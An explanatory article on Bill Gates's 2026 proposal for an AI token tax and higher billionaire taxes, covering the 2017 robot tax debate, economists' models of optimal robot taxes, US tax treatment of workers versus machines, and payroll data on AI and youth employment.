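# Bill Gates's October 2026 call for an AI token tax and higher taxes on billionaires

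## What Gates told The Observer in October 2026

In October 2026 Bill Gates, the billionaire co-founder of Microsoft, told The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, that artificial intelligence (AI) and humanoid robots will keep taking over paid work from people. He wants governments to tax the use of AI and spend the money on the unemployed and on retraining, and he thinks billionaires, himself included, should pay more tax. He named bioterrorism and cyberattacks as the most urgent threats from AI, and said that humans could lose control of AI by the late 2020s.

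Gates had already made most of these points, often more precisely, in an August essay and a series of later interviews. They include forecasts, proposals and statements about his own finances, which should be judged separately. He could be wrong about how fast jobs will vanish and still be right that tax law favours machines over workers, and his willingness to pay more tax is not evidence on either point.

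### His position and interests

Gates ran Microsoft until 2000 and left its board in 2020. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), Gates describes his life as two jobs, the first at Microsoft and the second in philanthropy. The Gates Foundation, which works mainly on global health, gave away more than $100 billion in its first 25 years, and Gates has set a 20-year deadline for giving away virtually all of his wealth.

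Gates discloses continuing ties to Microsoft and the wider technology industry, and has promised the profits to his foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Microsoft is among the companies racing to help corporate customers adopt AI that could replace many workers. Microsoft also took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A tax on AI use would make both companies' products more expensive, so Gates is arguing against his own financial interest in proposing it. His forecasts may favor that interest, because anyone who says that AI will soon outperform people at nearly everything is also describing a very valuable product. His promise to give the profits away only partly removes the interest, since he chairs the foundation that would receive them. This seems a mild reason to check his forecasts against other people's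 data, and hardly any reason to distrust the tax proposal.

### What he expects to happen

Gates told The Observer that firms will "hire the robot, fire the human and never look back". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he thinks AI will spread across the whole economy, leaving little room for one industry to take in the people another has let go. This is his answer to the usual objection that earlier machines destroyed jobs too, and that workers moved from farms to factories and later to offices. He also predicts, in remarks that Tech Brew reported, that people will eventually be "vastly inferior to the AI doing the job".

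The argument depends on AI spreading quickly across many occupations. If it reaches some occupations years before others, displaced workers can move to those it hasn't reached, and the old pattern can continue for a while. Gates's own timetable is somewhat staggered. Fortune (2026) summarised it as customer support, software engineering and paralegal work going first, with construction and hospitality shifting to robots by the end of the decade. This part of the forecast can be checked, because employment in the first group should already be falling relative to similar occupations where AI can do less of the work.

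Gates's claim is mostly about what happens to workers after they are displaced. Data on those outcomes, and on hiring and employment by occupation and age, would test it better than a count of layoffs. Displacement means the loss of a job, or of a job opening, because a machine or an AI system does the work, so a layoff count misses the displacement that occurs when a firm stops recruiting junior staff. The count may also include layoffs that a company blames on AI but that have another cause, such as weak sales.

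Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reported Gates's view that AI crossed danger thresholds in biology and hacking early in 2026. Researchers can examine this claim now by testing what the models can do and how much they help a person with little training. His estimate that bioterrorism is about 50 times as great a risk as a natural pandemic, which Tech Brew also reported, is much harder to examine. It compares the risks of two rare events, one of which has never happened on the scale he fears, so it is best read as a measure of how worried he is.

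The forecast about control is even looser. Gates told The Observer that AI *could* escape human control by the late 2020s, so he will not strictly have been wrong if this hasn't happened by 2030. In support, he told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the AI industry is passing its own warning signs one after another while almost nobody says so aloud. It is a matter of record whether companies have passed thresholds they set for themselves, and this bears on the forecast but doesn't settle it.

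### What he wants governments to do

Gates's main proposal is a tax on AI use, possibly a "token tax". A token is a small unit of text, image or sound that an AI model reads or produces. A short common word is usually one token, a long or rare word may take several, and 1,000 English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens.

AI companies charge by the token for much of what they sell. A business that connects its own software to a model typically pays one price per million tokens the model reads and a higher price, often several times higher, per million it writes. If those prices are $5 and $25, a customer service reply for which the model reads 1,300 tokens and writes 400 costs about 1.7 cents. Costs rise when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps, because it may reread the accumulated material at each step. At the same prices, an agent that reads 20 million tokens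 and writes 500,000 in a day would cost $112.50, before any discount for repeated material. Many people and companies instead pay a flat monthly subscription and never see a token count, although the provider still keeps one.

A token tax could take a fixed amount per token or a percentage of what the customer pays. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates wants the tax to make replacing people more expensive and to provide money for those who still lose work. These aims partly conflict, since a tax high enough to stop firms from automating would collect little from them.

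The case for such a tax rests on how governments now tax workers and machines. A payroll tax is a tax on wages, paid by employer and employee, that mainly funds social insurance. The main US payroll tax, known as FICA after the Federal Insurance Contributions Act, pays for Social Security pensions and for Medicare, the health programme for older people. Employer and employee each pay 7.65% of wages, though most of this applies only up to an annual cap. On a salary of $60,000, each pays $4,590, so the two programmes lose $9,180 a year if a machine takes over the job and the worker finds no other.

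In an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, which TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026) covered, Gates argued that robots should bear payroll taxes when they replace workers. The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) explains that governments would define a unit of labour and tax it the same way whether a person or a machine supplied it. Because a machine has no wage to tax, somebody would have to decide how much labour a given robot or a million tokens amounts to.

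His other complaint about the tax system is immediate expensing, which lets a firm deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year of purchase. The older method, depreciation, spreads the deduction over the years the equipment is in use. Congress made immediate expensing permanent for most equipment in 2025. In an August essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Gates contrasted the payroll tax due on an employee with the quick write-off for a robot and concluded, "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

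The direction is right, but the payroll tax matters far more than immediate expensing. If a company that pays the 21% federal tax on profits buys a $60,000 robot that lasts five years, immediate expensing saves it $12,600 in tax in the first year. Even depreciation saves the same amount in five yearly parts of $2,520. Expensing therefore only gives the company the money sooner, which at 5% interest is worth about $1,100 over the robot's life. The company can also deduct a worker's wages in the year it pays them, so expensing gives the robot the same treatment as the worker. The payroll tax puts the worker at a disadvantage, because the employer's share on a $60,000 salary costs the company about $3,600 every year after its own deduction.

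The distinction matters even more for AI delivered over the internet. A firm that buys tokens owns no machine, so it deducts the bill as an ordinary running cost, much as it deducts wages. Immediate expensing helps whoever owns the chips and the data centre. Repealing it would affect AI use only indirectly, through the provider's prices, while a token tax would tax that use directly.

According to The News International, Gates argues that cost savings alone should not dictate how fast organisations automate. Economists can't prove or refute that, because whether a society should slow automation is partly a question of values. They can estimate how many jobs a given tax would preserve, how much it would raise and how much it would slow growth, but they would need a tax rate, which Gates's proposal doesn't include.

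Gates told The Observer that the tax should help pay for retraining. But Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reported that he expects AI to outperform people at so wide a range of work that retraining alone will not be enough. If he is right, most of the money would have to go to income support, and people would need it for longer than the usual spell of unemployment.

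### What he says about his own taxes

Gates told The Observer that he has paid about $14 billion in tax and would pay around $40 billion. The second figure seems to be a lifetime total under rules he would prefer, because Perry (2024), in *Bill Gates*, quoted him as saying that he would be "tens of billions poorer" if he had designed the tax system.

Whether $14 billion is a great deal depends on what one compares it with. Income is what a person receives over a period, such as wages, dividends or the profit on shares sold. Wealth is what a person owns at a given moment, less debts. For most employees the two rise and fall roughly together. The founder of a large company can become much wealthier while having little taxable income, because US income tax generally does not apply to unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold.

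If a founder's $100 billion in shares rises by 10% in a year, the founder is $10 billion richer but owes no income tax on the rise. If the founder then sells $1 billion of shares that cost next to nothing, the federal tax at the top rate of 23.8% is about $238 million. The effective tax rate (tax paid as a share of a chosen base) can correctly be given as 23.8% of that year's income or 2.4% of that year's increase in wealth. Eisinger, Ernsthausen and Kiel (2021), in *The Secret IRS Files*, used leaked records from the US tax authority to make the second kind of comparison. They found that some of the richest Americans paid little income tax relative to their fortunes, and in some years none.

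"Billionaires should pay more" can mean a higher tax rate on the income they report, a tax on gains they have not yet realised, or a wealth tax, which is a yearly charge on what a person owns. The sums involved differ enormously. In November 2026, Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* that Gates sees governments as primarily responsible for dealing with inequality, with philanthropy as a safety net paid for out of whatever is left over.

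His account of his own tax bill has been consistent for years. In February 2019 The Washington Times (2019) quoted him saying that he had paid more than $10 billion and should have paid more, when his fortune was about $96.5 billion. A rise from $10 billion to $14 billion over the next seven years is plausible for someone who kept selling shares, but both figures are his own and US tax returns are confidential. The $40 billion is even less certain, because it depends on which rules he has in mind, when they would have begun, and whether he would have held and sold the same shares under them.

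## The 2017 robot tax proposal and what economists made of it

Gates first proposed taxing machines that replace workers in February 2017, when people worried mostly about factory robots and driverless lorries. Economists took up the idea at once, and several later calculated how large such a tax should be. Most of their estimates are a few per cent of a robot's price, far less than Gates seemed to have in mind, and they justified the tax with reasons he did not give.

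### The Quartz interview

Kevin Delaney, then editor in chief of the business news site Quartz, asked Gates whether governments should tax the installation of factory robots to pay for retraining. In Delaney's transcript (2017), Gates gives the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays income and social security taxes on it. If a robot does the same work, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level".

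Taken literally, Gates's proposal would mean a heavy tax. In 2017 a single American earning $50,000 owed about $5,600 in federal income tax, and worker and employer together owed another $7,650 in payroll tax. The same taxes on a robot would come to about $13,000 for every year it worked. But Gates did not name a rate or explain how to value a robot's work.

Gates wanted the tax partly to replace lost revenue and partly to slow automation "somewhat", so that governments could find out which communities it hurt most and which transition programmes worked. He expected machines to become good enough at many jobs at about the same time, and said robots would do warehouse work, driving and room cleaning within 20 years.

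The money was to help displaced workers move into looking after elderly people, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs. Gates thought this work needed human empathy and was badly short of people. He also thought government would have to organise the move, because businesses would not direct spare labour towards people with low incomes. In 2017 he assumed there was plenty of useful work for the people robots displaced, but by 2026 he was much less sure.

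Gates himself touched on the main practical difficulty, which is defining what counts as a robot. He said innovation takes many forms and wondered what to call a system that lets restaurant customers enter their own orders. He still thought a tax was better than banning some kinds of automation.

### The vote in the European Parliament

The European Parliament voted on robotics rules on 16 February 2017, the day before Quartz published the interview, so its decision was not a response to Gates. Parliament was not voting on a robot tax, although news reports described the decision as rejecting one.

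Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, led the legal affairs committee's work on the draft. That draft, the European Parliament's *REPORT with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asked only that a tax on a robot's work, or a fee for using and maintaining one, "should be examined" as a way to fund support and retraining for the unemployed. It also called for a debate on the future of tax and social systems, including a possible basic income. Members dropped both passages from the text they adopted, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), but still asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to analyse how robots and AI could affect social security finances.

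The resolution passed by a large majority, but sources differ on the count. The press release that EU Reporter (2017) carried gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while a summary in the European Parliament's database gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but it had to give reasons if it refused.

The robotics industry was pleased. Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017) quoted an industry federation as saying that a robot tax would have harmed competitiveness and employment. Delvaux complained that some coalitions in Parliament had refused a forward-looking debate about workers, according to TNW's *How Bill Gates uses AI, and why he thinks nobody is preparing*. TNW added in August 2026 that no EU member state had proposed such a tax since. South Korea has come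 closer, but only by reducing the incentives it gave firms to install robots, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022).

### Summers's objections

Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary, replied to Gates on 5 March 2017 in a newspaper column, *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*. Summers (2017) agreed that job losses and inequality were serious problems but thought Gates's remedy "profoundly misguided".

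Summers first questioned how a robot tax would define its target. He pointed out that airport kiosks that print boarding passes, word processors and mobile banking all save labour, and that vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. He saw no logic in singling out robots, and doubted that experts could separate inventions that replace labour from those that make it more productive, let alone that the US tax authority could. This objection still applies to a tax on AI use. Such a tax would be easier to measure, since providers already count tokens, but the count would not show whether the AI had helped a nurse or replaced a clerk.

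Summers also argued that many machines improve the product as well as cutting its cost. Robots help surgeons operate more accurately, and driverless cars will probably be safer. Competitors copy a good invention, so the inventor keeps only a small part of its benefit. By that reasoning, governments have as much cause to subsidise robots as to tax them. He also warned that firms might move production abroad to escape the tax.

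Summers's most important objection was that a robot tax could leave the economy smaller. Suppose, he wrote, that 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop anyone from building them, and society would lose the extra output. He thought it would be better to let the robots work, then tax and redistribute the gains. Gates's proposal, he wrote, risked becoming "protectionism against progress". He preferred better education and retraining, wage subsidies for the worst-hit groups, infrastructure investment and perhaps public jobs.

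Other economists disputed the premise or the timing. Bessen and Cianciolo (2017), in *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*, denied that robots were destroying jobs. Robert Seamans of New York University agreed that automation called for new fiscal policy but thought a robot tax was bad policy given the data then available. He argued that taxing robots that complement workers would reduce hiring and wage growth, as Pringle (2026) recalled in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*.

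Summers's case depends on the gains being redistributed. If the economy grows by the output of 50 extra people and the displaced workers get none of it, the growth does not help them. Gates has since replied that a richer society can afford some inefficiency to keep people in work. Economists have instead asked what a government can do when it cannot direct compensation precisely to the people who lose.

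### Why economists usually leave machines untaxed

The standard argument against taxing machines comes from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under the theorem's conditions, a government should not tax intermediate goods, which are things that firms use to produce other things, even if it has to raise money through taxes that distort people's choices. It should tax what people earn and consume, and leave firms free to produce in the cheapest way.

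Suppose a job takes either $100 of labour or a robot that uses up $80 of labour and materials. A $30 tax raises the robot's cost to $110, so the firm keeps the worker. The country then spends $100 of resources on a job it could have done for $80, and the tax raises nothing because nobody buys the robot. Without the tax, the country has $20 more to share out. In principle, the government can collect part of that from whoever gained and use it to compensate the displaced worker in full.

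The difficulty is in taxing "whoever gained". *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised until 2020) explains that the theorem requires a government with enough separate taxes to influence every relative price in the economy. That government would have to tax a machine operator and a software engineer at different rates even when they earned the same income. Real income taxes depend on how much people earn, and the tax authority does not know how much they could have earned.

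This limits how generous a government can be. For example, an operator who earns $20 an hour makes $32,000 a year by working 1,600 hours, and an engineer who earns $80 an hour could make the same by working 400. If the government gives large benefits to everyone on $32,000, some engineers will cut their hours to collect the benefits. The government must therefore keep the benefits smaller than it would like, or lose tax from its most productive workers.

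A robot tax can loosen this constraint a little. With fewer robots, firms want more operators, whose work robots replace, and have less use for engineers, whose work robots make more valuable. If the operator's wage rises to $21 and the engineer's falls to $78, the operator earns $33,600 in the same hours, and the engineer would have to work about 430 hours to match it. Engineers then have slightly less reason to pose as low earners, so the government can afford slightly better benefits. It must weigh that gain against the output lost because firms no longer use the cheapest method.

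The argument holds only if robots change relative wages. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that if different kinds of labour are perfect substitutes, so that relative wages are fixed, taxes should not distort production, even under an ordinary income tax. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that this result can fail when workers are imperfect substitutes. Later work on robot taxes mostly tries to quantify Naito's exception.

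### A small tax that ends with a generation

In Rebelo and colleagues' model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. Any input with these two effects counts as a robot, so the term covers software too. Before starting work, people choose a permanent occupation, at a cost that varies from person to person. They work for four decades and are retired for two. The price of robots keeps falling.

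The model starts from US data for 1987, when 56% of workers had routine jobs and non-routine workers earned 19% more. Its other settings are based on changes in wages and occupations up to 2017. In the model, if the tax system stays as it is and robots keep getting cheaper, routine wages fall, non-routine wages rise and inequality grows sharply.

The best policy in this model taxes robots at 5.1% of their purchase price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028, 0.6% in the decade from 2038 and nothing after that. The tax is meant to help older routine workers, who chose their occupation before robots became cheap and can no longer switch. Young people can still choose, and generous support for routine work would draw more of them into disappearing occupations. The government therefore offers future routine workers less, which encourages young people to acquire other skills. Once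 the older generation has retired, the robot tax is no longer needed.

The plan works only if people believe the government will end the tax as promised. At every later date, some routine workers will no longer be able to retrain, and a government that cares about them will want to tax robots again. Rebelo and colleagues assume the government keeps its promise. A real government might well not, and a robot tax introduced as temporary could last much longer than the model recommends.

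These rates are small compared with what Gates described. A 5.1% tax on a $100,000 robot is a single payment of $5,100. The taxes on a $50,000 worker come to about $13,000 a year, or $65,000 over a robot's five-year working life. Existing taxes would also cover part of the $5,100. Rebelo and colleagues estimate that after the 2017 US tax reform, taxes on the income from equipment already amounted to 1.8% of a robot's price.

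They also reject Gates's argument about revenue. In their model, automation raises output and total tax receipts, so the government has no lost revenue to replace. But this result depends on the government being able to tax non-routine workers, whose wages keep rising. Software engineering and paralegal work, which Gates in 2026 put among the first jobs to disappear, are mostly non-routine. If AI replaces these workers as well, much of the extra income will go to the owners of the machines, and receipts will depend on how heavily the government taxes those owners. The model is therefore a poor guide to the future Gates now predicts, though it is a good guide to automation that hurts one half of the workforce and helps the other.

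### What wage data imply about the rate

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. They allow for any number of worker types and derive a formula for the best tax on robots from quantities that researchers can, at least in principle, measure. In simplified notation it is:

t ≈ the sum, over all income groups, of τ × (x ÷ R) × (h ÷ (1 + m)) × g

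Here t is the tax as a share of the robot's price, τ is the group's marginal income tax rate (the tax on an extra dollar earned), x is the group's total earnings and R is the country's total spending on robots. Both h and m measure how strongly working hours respond to pay, but only m includes the effect of being richer, which makes people want more leisure. Finally, g is the percentage by which 1% more robots widens the wage gap between one income group and the next.

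If robots lowered all wages by the same percentage, g would be zero and so would the robot tax, no matter how far wages fell, because a government can deal with a uniform fall through the income tax. The robot tax is also zero if marginal income tax rates are zero, because there is then no income-tax distortion for it to reduce.

For g, Costinot and Werning used estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared US local labour markets that adopted industrial robots at different speeds between 1990 and 2007. Dizikes reports that in this research one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%, and each manufacturing robot replaced about 3.3 workers. A 1% increase in robots widened the gap between neighbouring tenths of the wage distribution by about 0.005% on average. Total US earnings were 245 times total spending on robots.

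With h and m both set at 0.5, the formula gives a tax of 4.28%. The result is fairly sensitive to m, on which economists disagree. If m is zero, the third term rises from one third to one half, which raises the tax to 6.42%. Using effective marginal tax rates instead of statutory ones lowers the tax to 3.83%.

Other versions of the work give lower rates, from 1% to 3.7%. Dizikes reports that range from the article published in an economics journal in late 2022, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports it from a working paper. The rate is in single digits in every version. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

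Costinot and Werning also show, in a simple version of their model, that the best tax on robots can fall as robots spread, even while inequality rises. The best tax depends on how much one more robot adds to inequality, and in that version each new robot adds less as robots become common. They also found that where a country's income tax is badly designed, fixing it can do far more good than taxing machines.

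The 4.28% rate doesn't carry over to AI, because it is based on industrial robots before 2007, when the United States had little more than one per 1,000 workers. Applying the formula to AI would require new estimates of how AI changes relative wages, and these could even reverse the rate's sign. If AI mainly lowers the pay of programmers and lawyers, it narrows wage gaps, g becomes negative and the formula gives a subsidy instead of a tax. The rate also depends on spending. Costinot and Werning estimated that Chinese imports affected wage gaps about as much as robots did, but Americans spent far more on the imports, so their estimate of the best tariff was only 0.07%. Companies now spend much more on AI than they spent on industrial robots in 2007, which would also lower the rate unless AI's effect on wage gaps is correspondingly larger.

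Neither model includes involuntary unemployment. Workers choose their hours at the going wage, and those displaced by robots end up with lower pay. Gates's case rests largely on people who want work and cannot find it, so these papers leave out much of the harm he wants to prevent.

### A model in which firms automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives stronger support to a tax meant to slow automation. It describes competing firms that each gain by replacing workers with AI but together end up worse off, because the laid-off workers were also customers.

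A made-up example shows how this can happen. Ten similar firms sell to the same town, and each can save $20,000 by replacing a $50,000 employee with a $30,000 AI system. Each employee who finds no other job spends $30,000 a year less, which reduces sales at each of the ten firms by $3,000. If supplying one more customer costs almost nothing, a firm that automates alone gains $17,000. If all ten automate, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000 in sales, so every firm is $10,000 worse off and ten people have lost their jobs. Yet no firm can help itself by holding back, because it would give up its own saving and still lose sales from the other nine layoffs.

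Economists call such a cost to others an externality, and the usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes the cost. In the example, each layoff costs the other nine firms $27,000. A tax of that size on automating a job would turn the $17,000 gain into a loss, so the firms would keep their employees. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that retraining, income support and bargaining between firms cannot stop the race, because they don't remove each firm's incentive to automate. On this view, the tax would be worth having even if it raised no money.

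Whether total sales fall depends on where the money goes. The $30,000 that a firm pays for AI is income for the provider's staff and shareholders, and the $20,000 it saves goes to its own shareholders or to customers through lower prices. If these people spend the money in the same town, total sales need not fall. The trap arises only if they save more of it than the employee did, or spend it elsewhere. Both are plausible when AI profits flow to a few wealthy shareholders, but the size of the effect would have to be measured, and a central bank can offset part of a general fall in spending by cutting interest rates.

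*The AI Layoff Trap* also acknowledges that the externality may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs as fast as AI removes the old ones, so it identifies a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis. Its model assumes identical firms and leaves out how competition affects the kind of AI that companies develop. A race to automate could push them towards AI that replaces people rather than helps them, which would make the problem worse.

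### Does the tax system favour machines?

Serious research supports Gates's claim that the tax system encourages firms to use machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo compared effective tax rates on labour and capital. The rate on labour is the share of the cost of employing someone that goes in tax, and the rate on equipment is the share of the investment's return that goes in tax after all deductions.

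They found a wide gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. Brookings, the think tank that published the paper, puts the effective rate on labour above 28.5% in its summary. The Tax Foundation, a research group critical of the work, reports the paper's figures as 25% for labour over the past 40 years and, for equipment, software and buildings, 15% in the 1990s falling to about 5%. Rebelo and colleagues cite the same research for a rate on equipment and software alone of about 10% before the 2017 tax reform and 5% after it.

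Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that these taxes have caused more automation than is good for society. In their model, moving from the US tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. With more modest reforms, employment would rise by 1.14% to 1.96%, and a separate tax on automation would also help.

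Critics question both the rates and the proposed remedy. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that supermarket self-checkouts take over tasks without making the remaining staff more productive. The Tax Foundation replies that staff freed from the till can do other useful work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020) criticised how a related report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared taxes on labour and machinery, and warned that taxing equipment more would significantly lower wage growth. The warning has some merit, because a general tax on equipment would also apply to machine tools that make their operators more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this by suggesting a tax on automation itself, but that again raises Summers's question of who decides which machines count.

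The estimates also predate the 2025 law that made immediate expensing permanent. The 2017 reform had allowed it only temporarily, and the allowance began to shrink in 2023. The rules for equipment are now close again to those that followed the 2017 reform, so the effective rate is probably still near 5%.

The rate is low because immediate expensing in effect makes the government share both the cost of an investment and its return. A company that spends $100,000 on a machine and deducts it at once saves $21,000 in tax, so the machine costs it $79,000. If the machine earns $8,000 a year, the government takes 21% and leaves $6,320, which is 8% of $79,000, the same return the company would have earned without the tax. If the company borrows the money, it can usually deduct the interest too, and so receives a small subsidy to invest. Most of the remaining tax is what shareholders owe on dividends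 and gains from selling shares.

### A $40,000 wage against a $100,000 robot

The effective tax rate is 25% or more on labour and 5% on equipment, but a firm gains less from choosing machines over workers than that gap suggests, because much of the tax on labour is income tax that employees pay.

Suppose a profitable company can employ someone for $40,000 a year or buy a $100,000 robot that lasts five years and is then worthless. At 5% interest, the robot's price is equivalent to about $23,100 a year, and power, maintenance and software cost another $16,900. The robot therefore also costs $40,000 a year, so without taxes the company would have no financial reason to prefer either.

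The tax on profits does not change this if the company can deduct the robot's full cost immediately, as it does the wage. Each then costs the company $31,600 after the 21% tax saving. The table adds the other rules one at a time.

| What the company pays for | Yearly cost after tax |
|---|---|
| Employee, wage only | $31,600 |
| Employee, wage plus the employer's payroll tax | $34,020 |
| Robot, own money, immediate expensing | $31,600 |
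| Robot, own money, depreciation over five years | $32,040 |
| Robot, borrowed money, immediate expensing | $30,950 |
| AI service costing $40,000 a year | $31,600 |

The employer's payroll tax is 7.65% of the wage, or $3,060, which comes to about $2,420 after the company deducts it. This is the entire tax difference between the employee and a robot that the company buys with its own money. If Congress went back from immediate expensing to depreciation, the robot would cost $440 a year more, and more than four fifths of the gap would remain. Buying the robot on credit widens the gap by about $650 a year, because the company deducts both the full price and the interest. The lender may owe tax on that interest, but some lenders, such as pension funds, generally do not.

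Gates's talk of a nudge is therefore fair, because the payroll tax changes the company's decision only when the employee and the robot cost nearly the same. Under every rule in the table, the company would replace the employee if the robot cost $30,000 a year in total and keep the employee if it cost $50,000.

The table leaves out the employee's share of payroll tax, which is also $3,060. Including it, the job costs the employer $43,060 and pays the worker $36,940 before income tax. Over time employers probably pass much of their own share on to staff through lower wages, but that only changes who bears the tax, and the gap between the two figures remains. On the other hand, the price of an American-made robot already includes payroll tax on the people who built it.

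An AI service is a running cost, so expensing affects it only through the provider's prices, and the effect is small. If a third of the $40,000 bill covers chips and other equipment with a five-year life, immediate expensing lets the provider charge roughly $300 a year less than under depreciation, or under 1% of the bill. The payroll tax on the employee is about ten times that saving.

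## What the job figures showed by late 2026

By December 2026 the job figures supported the early part of Gates's forecast but little of the rest. American employers were hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. But US unemployment was lower than a year earlier, employment of older workers in the same occupations had mostly held steady or grown, and humanoid robots were still largely being tested.

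### How automation would spread from firm to firm

Gates expects competition to drive automation. When one firm automates and cuts its prices, its rivals must follow or lose customers. Where nobody needs to check the output, firms then leave the work entirely to machines. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said companies are just responding to market incentives, which may conflict with what is best for society.

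Suppose two contractors each charge banks $5 to answer a call, and spend $4 on staff time and $0.50 on other costs, leaving a profit of $0.50. One contractor then gives 60% of its calls to an AI system, which replaces the $4 of staff time with a $0.50 charge. Its average cost falls from $4.50 to $2.40 a call, so it can cut its price to $3.50 and still more than double its profit per call. The other contractor loses money at $3.50 unless it automates too. Once both automate, they need only 40% as many staff per call, and they will keep all their staff only if the banks buy two and a half times as many calls.

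Human checking slows job losses to AI. If a contractor spends $1.20 to have an employee review each AI call, and a mistake costs the contractor $40, the review pays for itself if it catches mistakes in more than 3% of calls. Once the AI makes fewer mistakes than that, the contractor saves money by dropping the review. A small gain in reliability could therefore eliminate many jobs quickly, which is a reason to be cautious about job figures that still look stable.

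If Gates is right, employment should weaken first where AI can finish a task alone. His reasoning is consistent with firms either dismissing people or not replacing those who leave.

### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study of pay records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It includes only firms with records in every month, so that changes in ADP's client list are not counted as hiring or firing.

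The study ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, using ratings based on GPT-4, and divided them into five groups. Receptionists, bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks rank fairly high, and construction workers rank low. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

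The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. News reports from that time often gave 13%, which came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the economy.

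The gap among young workers came from a drop in hiring since 2022. Over the same period, the rate at which they leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. These data therefore fit Gates's August warning that entry-level jobs would increasingly vanish, reported by Pringle (2026) in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, much better than his line about firing the human. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, replying to Gates in GeekWire, wrote that the damage is arriving as "jobs that never get posted".

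Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In some occupations users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and in others they mostly work through tasks with it. Employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. Working through tasks with Claude had no clear relation to young people's employment, and it was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49. This fits the mechanism Gates describes, in which people lose out where a machine can finish the work without them.

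Base pay hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI. But the data don't include bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed occupations.

### Rival explanations

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, while holding other differences between occupations constant. The figures below are not directly comparable with the 19%, which is based on broader groups.

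| Held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Higher interest rates are an obvious possible cause of the gap, since rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But allowing for them barely changes the gap, and the industries most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

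Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but that can't be the whole explanation either. Leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference to the result, and leaving out technology firms makes only a little. This also counts against the explanation that a 2022 tax change discouraged US firms from hiring programmers, as it may have done by ending the immediate deduction of research spending, including software development.

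The pandemic also raised employment in exposed occupations more generally. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. About 13 of those points reverse the pandemic gain, and the other 17 put relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. The decline also continued through the most recent year of data, long after a correction to pandemic hiring should have ended.

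Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weaker junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records, the link with AI remained. The two teams measured seniority differently, and neither result settles whether remote work explains the link.

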